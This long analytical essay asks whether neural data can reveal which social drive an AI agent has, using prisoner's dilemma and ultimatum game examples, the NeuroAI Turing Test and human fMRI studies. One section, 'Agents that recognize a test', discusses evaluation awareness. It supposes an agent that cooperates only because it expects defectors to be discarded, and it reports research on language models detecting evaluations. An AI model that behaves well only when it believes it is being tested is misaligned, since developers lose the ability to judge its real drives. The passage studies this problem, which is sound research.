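Suppose a researcher has trained fifty agents that all match human choices and wants to pick the best one. To each agent's behavioral score, the researcher adds a score for how well the agent matches recordings from each of several brain regions. These neural scores should help if the agents differ in their drives and the recordings reflect the difference. But recordings also reflect features of the tissue, such as how many cells respond to each quantity, and of the measurement, such as where the electrodes were. Each added neural score raises the totals of agents that share those features by chance, so the researcher can overfit by choosing an agent that fits the particular data well for reasons unrelated to the drive.

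Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game sees three offers: A is 5 dollars out of 10, B is 5 out of 20, and C is 10 out of 20. Only B is unfair, and only C pays more than 5 dollars. A researcher records from ten sites in the responder's brain, of which eight respond to the amount offered and two to unfairness. The researcher measures how differently the brain responds to two offers by counting the sites whose activity changes between them.

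The first agent has the right drive. It tracks the same two quantities as the brain, but with two units for money and eight for unfairness. The second agent cares only about money and has learned in repeated play that refusing an offer like B leads to better offers. Nine of its units track money, and one tracks this later gain and is active only at B. Both agents accept A and C and refuse B.

| | A to B | A to C | B to C | Correlation with the brain |
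|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 2 | 8 | 10 | |
| Agent that dislikes unfairness | 8 | 2 | 10 | −0.04 |
| Agent that values only money | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.99 |

The agent with the wrong drive wins easily because most of its units respond to money, as do most of the recorded sites.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) analyze this weakness in general terms in *Contravariance Theory*. Duplicating some of a network's units can drastically change its representational similarity score without changing what the network computes, and recording unevenly from a brain has a similar effect. One remedy is to predict each brain site from a weighted combination of the agent's units, since the weights can correct for duplicates. In this example, however, the two agents then tie, because the second agent's later-gain unit is active at B and silent at A and C, exactly like a unit that tracks unfairness. To break the tie,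 the researcher needs a situation that separates later gain from unfairness, such as a single round with a stranger.

The researcher could also test the winning agent on brain data from new people. That would catch an agent that won by fitting the noise in one set of recordings, but not one that won by fitting a feature of brain tissue that everyone shares. If the recorded region in most people has more cells that respond to money than to unfairness, an agent that fits this imbalance will keep winning.

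### Using the brain to work out the rules

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, accept that mental states can take many physical forms, and that we therefore cannot identify a type of mental state with a type of brain state. But they deny that this makes the brain irrelevant to finding out how the mind works.

Their example is chess, which people can play with wooden pieces, on a computer, or with coconuts in the sand. Someone who knows the rules learns nothing about pawn strategy from what the pawns are made of. But an observer trying to work out the rules by watching a game can learn a good deal from the pieces. If all the pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, they probably move the same way. A game played with coconuts might not offer this clue, but it is still useful where it exists.

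This reply is strong when the question is which drives people have. Researchers have to infer the human reward function, and the brain implements it, so physical details of the brain may be informative even if a silicon version of the same drive would look quite different.

Another set of invented numbers shows how this fits with multiple realizability. Suppose only 30 percent of agents with the right drive resemble the brain, because most workable designs look different, and 10 percent of agents with the wrong drive do. A match then triples the odds that an agent has the right drive. A mismatch multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, so it is only weak evidence against the drive. But if the researcher has selected for features of tissue, the 10 percent may rise. If it reached 30 percent while the other figure stayed the same, a match would not change the odds.

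McGrath and Russin claim only that multiple realizability is no reason for theories of the mind to ignore the brain, not that such theories must take account of it. They also reject an argument by William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999), who inferred from the usefulness of neuroscience that mental states are not multiply realized. A developer could make a similar mistake. Brain data might help identify the human drive without implying that an agent needs a brain-like form to have it.

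### How much freedom function leaves

Other critics doubt that minds could take so many physical forms. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that some psychological states have different physical realizations in different creatures. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, thinks this is much less likely than it seemed, because what something has to do limits what it can be made of. For example, color isn't one of the brain's functions, but probably no set of green materials could do everything a brain does. Neurons also communicate by more than electrical signals. Diffusing gases and neighboring support cells affect them, and the brain's information processing is closely linked to its metabolism.

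A program can represent arousal in Byrnes's compassion / spite circuit as a single number that scales the reward. In a person, arousal also changes the body, for instance by widening the pupils and making the skin conduct electricity better, and people can feel some of these changes. If these changes are part of how the drive works, such a program leaves out part of the mechanism.

But Cao's doubts mainly concern the whole range of mental states in ordinary life. In a footnote, she says she is agnostic or even optimistic about multiple realization for very specific capacities under restrictive conditions, because fewer properties matter there. Playing an ultimatum game in a scanner fits that description well. Her argument therefore gives little reason to think that an agent that plays the game as people do must resemble them internally, and more reason to expect a resemblance in an agent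 that could manage a human social life.

Polger and Shapiro criticize the comparison between minds and software, which they think makes multiple realization look obvious. Leaving physical detail out of a description doesn't make the thing described multiply realizable. Water is still H2O when somebody calls it "the stuff that fills the oceans". They also turn one of Fodor's examples against him: Gresham's law, which holds that bad money drives out good. The law originally described how people spend worn or clipped coins and save those of full weight, so it depends on the physical condition of the coins.

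Polger describes an experiment that at first seemed to support multiple realization. Researchers redirected ferrets' optic nerves to the auditory cortex, and the animals could still see to some extent. But skeptics pointed out that these ferrets saw much worse than normal ones and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex, so the partial function came with part of the usual structure.

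Developers therefore have reason to be suspicious of short descriptions. "Dislikes unfairness" might apply to both a person and a program only because it is so vague. Developers need to find out only whether the two respond alike in the situations that matter, and for the same reasons. They don't have to decide whether the two belong to a single natural kind, which is what much of the philosophical dispute is about.

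### Are economic games hard enough?

Two mechanisms that do the same job are much more likely to be alike if only a few mechanisms can do it than if thousands can. Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins proposed in 2024 that the number of workable mechanisms falls as the job gets harder, which they called the contravariance principle. This could explain why networks trained to recognize objects or sounds develop internal activity that resembles activity in the brain.

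Yamins and Nayebi have turned the principle into theorems about layered neural networks. Their measure of difficulty, m, concerns one layer at a time. It is the smallest number of units in that layer whose nonlinear responses a network of a given design needs to solve the task within a set error. (A nonlinear unit might, for example, stay silent until its input passes a threshold.) Now take two networks in which the activity of one is a linear transformation of the activity of the other, apart from a constant shift, in two neighboring layers. Provided that the units really are in use, the theorem guarantees that

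share of units with an exact counterpart ≥ m / d

where d is the number of units in the earlier of the two layers. If d is 100 and the task requires 80 of the units, at least 80 percent have an exact counterpart in the other network. If the task requires only two, the guarantee is 2 percent.

A second theorem applies to networks without redundant units. If two such networks agree in their final layer, their earlier layers must also match, down to individual units, apart from rare exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that similarity between brains and artificial networks is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. They acknowledge that nobody has yet established that brains are minimal in this sense, or that learning avoids the exceptions.

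The ultimatum game is far too easy by this measure. A responder only has to compare the offered share of the money with a threshold, which takes one or two nonlinear units. If offers are in whole dollars out of 10 dollars, a list of eleven answers would also work. Repeated games require some memory of the partner's past actions, but perhaps little else. In the veto game that Cabral and colleagues studied, a single cutoff for each student accounted for nearly all decisions. Many designs can produce behavior this simple, so the theorems imply almost nothing about what the successful ones have in common.

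But people don't learn these games from scratch. They have already spent years learning to handle social life, which is a very hard task. A developer could imitate this by training agents in a rich social environment and using the ultimatum game only as a test. The agents might then develop human-like ways of representing partners, offers and reputations, because few other ways would work.

Even then, the principle would apply mainly to what the agents had learned, whereas the drive is built in. The successes that Yamins and Nayebi cite are largely models of the cortex, which Byrnes assigns to the Learning Subsystem. Two agents could represent an unfair offer in almost the same way because their environment allowed few alternatives, and still attach different rewards to it.

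The theorems also make neural-level matching look less useful for hard tasks. Yamins and Nayebi point out that when a task is hard enough, success alone forces a detailed internal match. A developer who had tested behavior on such a task would learn little more by looking inside the agents. Looking inside would reveal more in easy games, but many of the differences will be incidental.

### Matching variables wherever they are

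People who want only functional organization to match can still examine an agent's internal signals. They look for the quantities that the candidate specification names and check how those quantities affect each other, regardless of where in the agent they are. Cao and Yamins defend a related standard for models in neuroscience. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) explains that their standard relaxes an earlier requirement that a model's parts correspond fairly directly to parts of the real mechanism. Under the relaxed standard, a model can omit detail and still explain how the brain does something.

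Byrnes treats his own proposal this way when he says that one piece of pseudocode can correspond to several plausible circuits. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he guesses that the brain represents friend and enemy with two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as the hypothalamus does for hunger and fullness. An agent could instead use one number that is positive for friends and negative for enemies. He also describes where the brain subtracts a prediction from the actual outcome as a low-level implementation detail.

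A researcher would test the relations between the variables. In the compassion / spite circuit, for example, replacing a friend with an enemy should reverse the effect of the other person's apparent pleasure on reward. A developer can set these variables directly in the agent and watch the reward. With people, an experimenter can vary who the other person is and how that person seems to feel, then look for a signal with the same pattern anywhere in the brain. Searching many regions makes it more likely that the pattern will turn up by chance, so the experimenter should confirm it in new data.

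Some differences in the variables do matter. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats help other rats, for example by freeing them from restraints. He thinks the rats might have something like the compassion / spite circuit, but he also mentions a simpler possibility, that happy rats make a particular squeak that other rats find rewarding. Both mechanisms could produce the same helping behavior, but only the first includes an estimate of how the other animal feels. An agent built on the second might find a recording of squeaks just as rewarding.

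Other cases are harder to classify. Byrnes wonders whether arousal scales only the reward from compassion and spite or makes everything good seem better and everything bad seem worse. In a study of how people react to the feelings of others, the two versions could give the same results. They would differ once the agent also had to find food or avoid injury. So researchers have to decide which situations the agent should handle before they can dismiss this difference as incidental.

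## The view that internal matches catch what behavior hides

An agent can match people's behavior in every situation a researcher has tested and still differ from them in what it finds rewarding. Those who favor neural-level matching worry that this difference will appear only once the agent is in use. They think comparing internal signals could reveal it earlier.

### Two reasons to cooperate

Suppose an agent and a partner play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the payoffs used earlier. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. After each round, the game continues with probability δ. The partner cooperates until the agent defects, and then defects forever.

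A selfish agent's only reward is its own payoff. By always cooperating, it can expect 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). By defecting at once, it gets 5 now and 1 in each later round. Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5, the threshold mentioned earlier for selfish players.

An agent that gets an additional reward of 3 whenever both players cooperate earns 6 from mutual cooperation and 5 from defecting on a cooperator. It therefore cooperates even in a single round if it thinks the partner is more likely than not to cooperate. If it thinks the partner will cooperate with probability q, cooperating brings 6q on average and defecting brings 5q + (1 − q), so cooperating is better whenever q is above 0.5.

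A researcher who tests both agents at a δ of 0.9 will see no difference. The selfish agent can expect 30 from cooperating and 14 from defecting, and the agent with the bonus can expect 60 and 14. Both therefore cooperate in every round, as people might. A thousand more rounds would look the same, as would tests at 0.6 or 0.95. But if the researcher announces a last round and the partner keeps cooperating, the selfish agent defects, because defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3, while the agent with the bonus continues to cooperate.

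The two agents' reward functions differed even in the rounds where their choices were identical. If people find mutual cooperation rewarding in itself, some signal in their brains should presumably reflect that even when their choices do not. A brain recording made at 0.9 could then be evidence for one agent over the other before anyone had tried a last round.

The researcher would have to choose carefully what to record, because brain signals have no units that would show whether a response stands for 3 or for 6. The researcher could compare the response to earning 3 through mutual cooperation with the response to receiving 3 from a machine. For the selfish agent the two rewards are equal, while for the agent with the bonus the first is twice the second. Prediction errors would be less useful, because once both agents have learned that the partner cooperates, they fully expect their reward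 and its arrival produces no error in either.

### Untested differences and undetectable ones

Feather and colleagues express the general point with two functions. In one system, f turns a situation x into an internal representation and g turns that representation into behavior; f′ and g′ do the same in a second system. If g(f(x)) differs from g′(f′(x)), the systems must differ in f, in g, or in both, but they may also differ in f and g when their behavior is the same. This is true of any system with internal states, but it covers two kinds of case with very different consequences for a developer.

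Some internal differences, such as whether all the agent's rewards are doubled, cannot change which action is best. A developer who cares only about what the agent will do can ignore them, but they might matter to a neuroscientist who wants to know how strongly people experience a reward.

The cooperation bonus is different, because one last round reveals it. A defender of behavioral testing can therefore reply that the researcher merely chose poor tests, and that experimenters have already used last rounds to separate intrinsic from instrumental reciprocity in people. That reply is correct for these two agents, and a last round costs much less than a brain scan.

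Choosing the right test is easy here because we built the agents and know where their behavior diverges. A researcher trying to identify a human drive doesn't know this in advance, but internal evidence could suggest where to look. For example, if people's brains responded more strongly to money earned with a partner than to the same amount from a machine, it would make sense to test whether they keep cooperating when cooperation no longer pays. Gul and Pesendorfer could accept this use of brain data, since the conclusion would still rest on people's choices.

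The case for internal evidence is stronger when nobody can run the decisive behavioral test, such as observing what an agent does once it has lasting power over everyone else. It is also stronger when the agent may not believe the test situation is real.

### Agents that recognize a test

An announced last round distinguishes the two agents only if the selfish one believes its choice has no later consequences. Suppose it has learned that developers discard agents that defect in tests. Defecting would gain it 2, so it will cooperate if it expects passing to bring a later benefit worth more than 2. Its choice is then the same as that of an agent that finds cooperation rewarding.

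Large language models can tell tests from real use better than chance, though the small agents that researchers train on social rewards are far too simple to do so. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test (413) or real use (333). They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three families of closed models the newest did best.

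These scores measure what models can do when asked. They don't show that a model notices a test unprompted or acts differently because of it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) makes the same criticism of measuring awareness by asking. Li and colleagues also drew their examples of real use from public sources, which may not resemble a company's ordinary traffic.

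The evidence is mixed on whether evaluation awareness changes behavior. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always verbalize it. It said the effects on behavior in another model, Opus 4.8, appeared "only modest". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted or removed statements of awareness in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the internal representation of being tested changed safety-relevant behavior. These findings may be compatible, because a model's written reasoning needn't include everything that influences its answer.

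A capable agent may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. That is a reason to look inside it, but its internal signals may also differ between testing and use. A developer would learn more by checking whether an internal representation of being tested affects the agent's choice to cooperate.

### Agents with built-in social rewards

Researchers have already trained agents on social rewards. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model of fairness that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999. For two players, the reward is

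own payoff − α × (amount behind the other) − β × (amount ahead of the other)

Each amount counts as zero if the player isn't behind or ahead, respectively. Hughes and colleagues compare the α term to envy and the β term to guilt. With more than two players, the agent averages the penalties over all the others. Players in a longer game earn rewards at different times, so the researchers had the agents compare running totals in which older rewards gradually lose weight.

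Researchers at DeepMind tested agents with a guilt or envy term in two video games for groups of five. In Cleanup, players collect apples, but the apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the field to clear waste from a river. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few other apples remain nearby, and an area that players strip completely never recovers. Players can also pay 1 to fine another player 50. Ordinary selfish agents did badly in both games. In Cleanup, groups of agents with the guilt term did much better, and two of the five members regularly cleared waste. In Harvest, a single agent with the envy term could keep the group from exhausting the apples by fining those who took too many.

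Hughes and colleagues attribute much of this to timing. The damage from taking too many apples comes slowly, and learning algorithms have trouble connecting it with the action that caused it. The social penalty comes almost at once. When the researchers delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared. So a selfish agent that was better at learning long-term consequences might sometimes show the same restraint, and researchers could not tell from a good group outcome which kind of agent had produced it.

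Most of the measures were group outcomes of this sort, such as total reward, how equally the players shared it, and how long the apples lasted. Hughes and colleagues also made a version of the dictator game in which an agent could press a button to send all its uneaten apples to another player, which could only reduce the sender's payoff. Agents with the guilt term pressed it significantly more often than selfish agents did. The direction of this result matches human experiments, in which most people give away between 10 and 50 percent of their money. The researchers did not have people play the video games or use any brain data.

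The guilt term also makes the earlier example harder. If β is 0.6 and there is no envy term, an agent that defects on a cooperator ends up 5 ahead, so its reward is 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2, which is less than the 3 it gets from mutual cooperation. So it cooperates in the last round too. In a dictator game with 10 dollars, keeping everything gives it 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4, and an equal split gives it 5.

| | Selfish agent | Agent with cooperation bonus | Agent with guilt term |
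|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for mutual cooperation | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Reward for defecting on a cooperator | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Choice when δ is 0.9 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| Choice in the last round | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| Dictator game | keeps everything | keeps everything | gives half |

The last round shows that an agent isn't purely selfish, but it takes a further game to find out which social reward it has.

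Recording an agent's internal signals in a narrow set of situations can hide a drive, just as watching its choices in those situations can. At a δ of 0.9, the guilt term is always zero because both players earn the same amount. The guilty and selfish agents both get a reward of 3 in each round of steady cooperation, so a researcher who recorded only those rewards would group them together, even though they act differently in the last round. The expected value of defecting differs, at 11 for the guilty agent and 14 for the selfish one, but the researcher could observe this only if the agents evaluated the option they rejected and the researcher knew where to find the result.

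### Rewards that resemble empathy

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, started from bodily needs instead of fairness. Their agents have an energy level, and a drive D that measures how far it is from its target. The reward for each step is proportional to the drop in D. An agent with what they call affective empathy has the drive

D = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

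In the simplest game, one agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner that has no other way to eat. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and its drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. Feeding a hungry partner therefore lowers the first agent's combined drive by about 1.5, and eating when hungry lowers it by about 2.9.

Yoshida and Man compared agents with and without this coupling, and let some of each kind see the partner's energy level. Agents without the coupling rarely passed food, even when they could see that the partner was hungry. Agents with the coupling kept both parties fed, passing food often and indiscriminately when they couldn't see the partner's state and more selectively when they could. The possessor gains nothing by passing food in this game, so, much as in an announced last round, only an agent that values the partner's well-being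 has a reason to help.

In a later version, Yoshida and Man (2025, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*) also had agents infer the partner's state from an outward expression made up of five numbers. The agent learned to decode its own energy level from its own expression, then applied the same decoder to the partner's. This is close to Byrnes's proposal that a predictor trained on a person's own pleasure can respond to how someone else seems to feel.

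One result shows how behavior can hide an internal fault. In a game where the agent had to carry food across a small grid, pairs in which the agent had the coupling and a trained decoder survived for 2,147 steps on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 558. When the researchers left the decoder in its random initial state, the pairs still survived for 1,628 steps, plus or minus 795. Pairs without the coupling lasted only about 300 to 370. Survival time therefore distinguished agents that had the social reward from agents that lacked it, but it was a poor guide to whether an agent had learned to read its partner. Checking the decoder's output against the partner's actual energy level would answer that question directly. (Training made a clearer difference for agents that could also use the partner's expression when choosing an action.)

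Yoshida and Man judged their agents by how long both members of a pair survived and how often one passed food to the other. Experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh inspired the first game, but the researchers did not compare the agents' choices with the monkeys' or with people's, and they used no neural recordings. Like the work by Hughes and colleagues, their experiments are good evidence that a particular reward can produce cooperation in a particular environment, but they do not show whether people have such a reward.

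### The NeuroAI Turing Test

A researcher who uses brain data for that purpose needs to decide how close a match is close enough. Feather, Khosla, Ratan Murty and Nayebi argue that the usual similarity scores can rank models but set no standard for success. They propose the NeuroAI Turing Test as a standard. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine succeeds if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. The NeuroAI version also requires the machine's internal representations to be indistinguishable from a brain's, within the range of normal variation between individuals.

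The test begins with recordings from several people or animals in the same set of situations, and with the model's internal activity in those situations. The researcher chooses a measure M of the distance between two sets of activity. If Xᵢ and Xⱼ are recordings from two individuals and Xₘ is the model's activity, there are two sets of distances to calculate:

brain to brain: M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of different individuals

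model to brain: M(Xₘ, Xᵢ) for every individual

The researcher then uses a two-sample test to estimate the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets came from the same distribution. Feather and colleagues suggest tests that make no assumption about the distribution's shape, such as the rank-sum test, which ranks all the distances together and checks whether one set tends to rank higher.

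A model passes if it meets two conditions. First, the p-value must be at least α, a threshold the researcher chose beforehand (unrelated to the envy term), so that the test detects no difference. Second, a summary such as the mean or median must indicate that model-to-brain distances are not systematically larger than brain-to-brain distances. Together, these conditions require a model to differ from a brain no more than brains differ from each other. A model of a whole person must also pass a comparable test of behavior, but researchers can test a model of a single brain region on its internal activity alone.

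Feather and colleagues report that models already reach about 90 percent of the agreement between individuals on some common tests of vision, but that the best models remain far below that level in a region of the frontal cortex of monkeys. Their examples mainly concern perception, navigation and physical prediction, so we can learn little from them about how the test would work for a social drive.

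The choice of M largely determines what passing means. Feather and colleagues leave that choice to the researcher and recommend several measures, partly because researchers can over-optimize any one score. For the agents above, M would have to be sensitive to the reward for cooperation, and not mainly to features the agents share, such as how they represent the payoffs.

### Passing with too little data

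The most serious objection to the test is that failing to find a difference in scarce data is weak evidence of similarity.

With only three subjects, for example, there are three brain-to-brain distances and three model-to-brain distances, and 20 ways to choose which three of the six ranks belong to the model. The lowest possible p-value in a one-sided rank-sum test is therefore 1/20, or 0.05, even if the model is farther from every brain than any brain is from another. If the researcher has set α at 0.05, the definition counts this as no detected difference. Every model then meets the first condition, however little it resembles a brain. The second condition might still exclude a bad model, but the definition doesn't specify how much larger the distances must be to count as systematically larger.

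More subjects help, but less than the number of distances suggests. Twenty people give 190 brain-to-brain distances, but each person contributes to 19 of them, so the distances are not independent. A standard two-sample test that treats them as independent can produce a misleading p-value.

Feather and colleagues acknowledge that the test can be too lenient. With limited samples and noisy measurements, brains may appear less alike than they are, which lowers the standard and may allow many models to meet it. They attribute this problem to the datasets rather than the test. Researchers can measure how the agreement between individuals changes as they record more neurons, present more situations, or repeat each situation more often. If the agreement keeps rising, they need more data. If it levels off, the remaining variation probably reflects real differences between individuals. Feather and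 colleagues cite work on the visual cortex of mice in which this kind of extrapolation showed that one recording method approached full agreement faster than another.

They also argue that scientists can only rule models out. A model that passes a test has survived one attempt to reject it, and researchers should try again with new situations and other measures. They compare this repeated testing to the many rounds of questions in Turing's test.

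This is a good answer to the charge that the test is useless, but it implies that a single pass may mean very little. Suppose, for example, that an agent with the right drive passes 95 percent of the time and that, with only a few subjects, an agent with the wrong drive passes 90 percent of the time. Passing then multiplies the odds in favor of the right drive by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If better data reduced the wrong agent's pass rate to 20 percent, passing would multiply the odds by 4.75. To estimate that rate, a researcher again needs an agent trained on the rival specification. A stricter alternative is to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and require enough data to rule out a difference of that size.

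Social drives pose a further difficulty that more data would not remove, because people's motives may vary. In a group of 20 people, for example, ten might find cooperation rewarding in itself and ten might cooperate only for later gain. If the distance between two people is 1 when their motives are the same and 3 when they differ, 100 of the 190 pairs have a distance of 3. A selfish agent would be at a distance of 1 from ten people and 3 from the other ten, and so would an agent with the cooperation bonus. Both sets of distances closely resemble the distances between people, so both agents pass. In a sense the result is correct, since some of these people are selfish too, but a developer who wanted an agent that finds cooperation rewarding in itself could not rely on that result.

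An agent that resembles nobody in particular might even do better. Feather and colleagues note that a model can be closer to individual brains than those brains are to each other if it reflects their average. An agent with a cooperation bonus of 1.5, halfway between the two groups, might achieve this closer match. Mutual cooperation would be worth 4.5 to it, less than the 5 it could get by defecting, so in a last round it would behave just like the selfish agent.

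The developer could instead compare the agent only with people who cooperated in a last round. The neural test would then depend on a behavioral one, but the brains in the comparison would at least belong to people who probably have the drive. For models that include an explanation of why individuals differ, Feather and colleagues mention the possibility of requiring the variation among copies of the model to match the variation among real individuals. For a social drive, that would mean training a population of agents with different motives and checking whether the agents that cooperate in the last round match the people who do.

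## Can human brain data tell one motive from another?

Matching agents to people by motive requires brain recordings that differ when motives differ. If two people do the same thing for different reasons and their scans can't be told apart, comparing an agent with those scans won't show whose reason the agent shares. The most direct way to test whether motives can be distinguished is to induce one in the laboratory and then try to identify it from the subject's brain activity.

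### Equal generosity from two motives

Grit Hein, Ernst Fehr and colleagues at the University of Zurich used brain data to tell one motive from another in an experiment published in *Science* in 2016. They randomly divided 34 people into an empathy group of 18 and a reciprocity group of 16. Each subject sat between two partners, who were secretly working with the experimenters. In the empathy group, the subject repeatedly watched one partner receive painful shocks. In the reciprocity group, one partner gave up money in several trials to spare the subject from shocks. The other partner did neither of these things and served as a baseline. Subjects in both groups received the same number of shocks themselves, so their own pain couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

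The subjects then divided money in a scanner. In each trial, they could maximize their own payoff or give up some of it so that the partner got more. They were generous more often to the partner who had been shocked (in the empathy group) or had helped them (in the reciprocity group) than to the baseline partner, and this increase was about the same in both groups. A Bayesian analysis put the probability that the two inductions had the same effect on generosity at 84 percent. The subjects' reported feelings suggest that the inductions worked as intended. Subjects in the empathy group gave more often if they had felt worse while watching the shocks, and those in the reciprocity group gave more often if they had felt better about the partner's sacrifice.

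During generous decisions, three regions were more active when the researchers had induced a motive than when the subject faced the baseline partner: the anterior insula, the anterior cingulate cortex (on the inner surface of the frontal lobes), and the ventral striatum (a deep region that responds to rewards). But no brain region differed significantly in activity between empathy and reciprocity, even at a very lenient threshold.

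Hein and her colleagues therefore looked at how the three regions influenced each other. They used dynamic causal modeling, which estimates these influences by fitting equations to the scans. In simplified form, the equation for the ventral striatum is

change in striatum = input from outside + a × insula + b × cingulate − decay

where each region's name stands for its activity, and a and b measure how strongly the insula and the cingulate drive the striatum. The full model had four such connections and three outside inputs, so it described each person's generous decisions toward each partner with seven numbers. The researchers subtracted the baseline partner's numbers from those for the other partner. They then gave the differences to a classifier, a program that learned from the other subjects how to tell the two groups apart and guessed which group this person belonged to.

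The classifier was right 68.4 percent of the time. When it used ordinary activity in the same three regions, it was right 55.2 percent of the time, and when it used the increase in generosity, 41 percent. Neither result was significantly better than chance. The most informative connection, from the insula to the striatum, was strongly positive when people repaid kindness and slightly negative when they acted from empathy or gave to the baseline partner.

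### What the accuracy is worth as evidence

If we assume that the classifier errs equally often in both directions, we can convert its 68.4 percent accuracy into a likelihood ratio. It would label someone "empathy" with probability 0.684 if they were in the empathy group and 0.316 if they were in the reciprocity group. The ratio is about 2.2, so an "empathy" label raises the probability that someone is in the empathy group from 50 to 68 percent. That is useful evidence, but one good behavioral test could easily provide more.

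Scientific American's *What's Your Real Motive for Being Altruistic?* gives the accuracy as nearly 80 percent. This corresponds to the 77 percent that the researchers obtained with only the three most informative connections, which would raise the ratio to about 3.3. I would trust the higher figure less, because they found the best number of connections by comparing accuracies in the same 34 people.

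Even the lower figure is uncertain. With 34 people, its rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from 53 to 84 percent, or ratios from about 1.1 to about 5. The researchers concluded that activity in the three regions contains no information about motive, but an accuracy of 55.2 percent is also compatible with a little information that the experiment was too small to detect.

The subjects' choices also revealed more about their motives than the 41 percent suggests. The researchers split the subjects into a more selfish half and a more generous half, based on how often they gave to the baseline partner. The selfish half became more generous after the empathy induction but not after the reciprocity induction, and the reverse was true of the generous half. The two inductions produced matching average increases, but in different people. So if a selfish person becomes generous to one partner,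 empathy is the more likely motive.

The groups in this comparison had only seven to nine people each, so the pattern needs confirmation. But it fits the results the researchers got when they added baseline data to the classifier. Including how often each subject gave to the baseline partner raised the accuracy from behavior alone to 64.2 percent, just short of statistical significance, and including the baseline values of the connections raised the accuracy from brain data to 83 percent. These accuracies correspond to likelihood ratios of about 1.8 and 4.9. The brain data still did better, but generosity in one task was a poor measure of what behavior can reveal.

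A defender of behavioral testing could also change the task by telling subjects that the partner who spared them from shocks had no choice. Someone who wants to repay kindness should then become less generous, because there was no kindness to repay. Someone who acts from empathy should care more about whether the partner is still suffering. This test would need no scanner, but Hein and her colleagues didn't run it.

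The experiment does not show whether brain scans can be used to distinguish intrinsic from instrumental cooperation. The researchers defined reciprocity as a desire to answer kindness with kindness, so both motives they studied were intrinsic. According to Scientific American, they planned to study the hope of future favors and the wish to protect one's reputation in later work. Those are the motives a developer would most want to distinguish from a social drive.

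The researchers also knew each subject's motive because they had induced it, so they could label the data used to train the classifier. A researcher studying spontaneous cooperation has no such labels. One could train a classifier on induced motives and apply it to ordinary behavior, but it might detect traces of the induction instead of the motive, such as the memory of watching a stranger in pain or of being rescued by a stranger. People who liked the helpful partner more also had a stronger connection from insula to striatum, so the signal could reflect liking as well as a wish to repay.

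The classifier is also hard to apply to an agent because it relies on connections between brain regions, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has no insula or striatum. The developer would first have to justify pairing each region with some part of the agent. Without that justification, the experiment supports the claim that motives differ in the human brain but doesn't provide a signal for the agent to match.

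### Why a response to cooperation is ambiguous

A simpler candidate is the response of the brain's reward regions to cooperation. In *A Neural Basis for Social Cooperation*, Rilling, Gutman and colleagues (2002) scanned 36 women while they played repeated prisoner's dilemma games of at least 20 rounds each. In each round, mutual cooperation paid each player $2 and mutual defection paid each $1. A player who defected on a cooperator got $3, and the cooperator got nothing.

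The ventral striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex responded more to mutual cooperation than to the other outcomes. In the striatum, mutual cooperation produced the largest response in 30 of 61 sessions, mutual defection in 19, and each of the other two outcomes in 6. Defecting on a cooperator often lowered striatal activity, although it paid the most.

The researchers included two useful controls. In the first of their two experiments, 19 women also did a task in which they picked a square on the screen and received a random payoff of 0 to 3 dollars. The striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex responded more to 2 dollars from mutual cooperation than to the same amount from this task. In the second experiment, 17 women always played against the same computer program but believed in two of the three games that their partner was a woman they had just met. When they knew their partner was a computer,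 mutual cooperation still activated part of the orbitofrontal cortex but not the striatum.

This could mean that people find cooperating with another person rewarding in itself. But these subjects played with the same partner for many rounds, and the experimenters had told them to maximize their earnings. When a subject and an unconstrained human partner both cooperated, they both did so again in the next round 79 percent of the time. Mutual cooperation was therefore worth more than 2 dollars to a subject, because it made further cooperation likely. In interviews after the scan, many subjects said they preferred mutual cooperation to the more profitable outcome of defecting on a cooperator. Some would have felt guilty about defecting, while others expected the partner to retaliate and reduce their earnings.

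The two agents from the earlier example show that the striatal response reveals little about motive. One values only its own payoff, and the other gets an additional 3 from mutual cooperation. Suppose each is starting a repeated game with the earlier payoffs and a 0.9 chance of another round. Each has decided to cooperate, thinks the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and expects mutual defection forever once either player defects.

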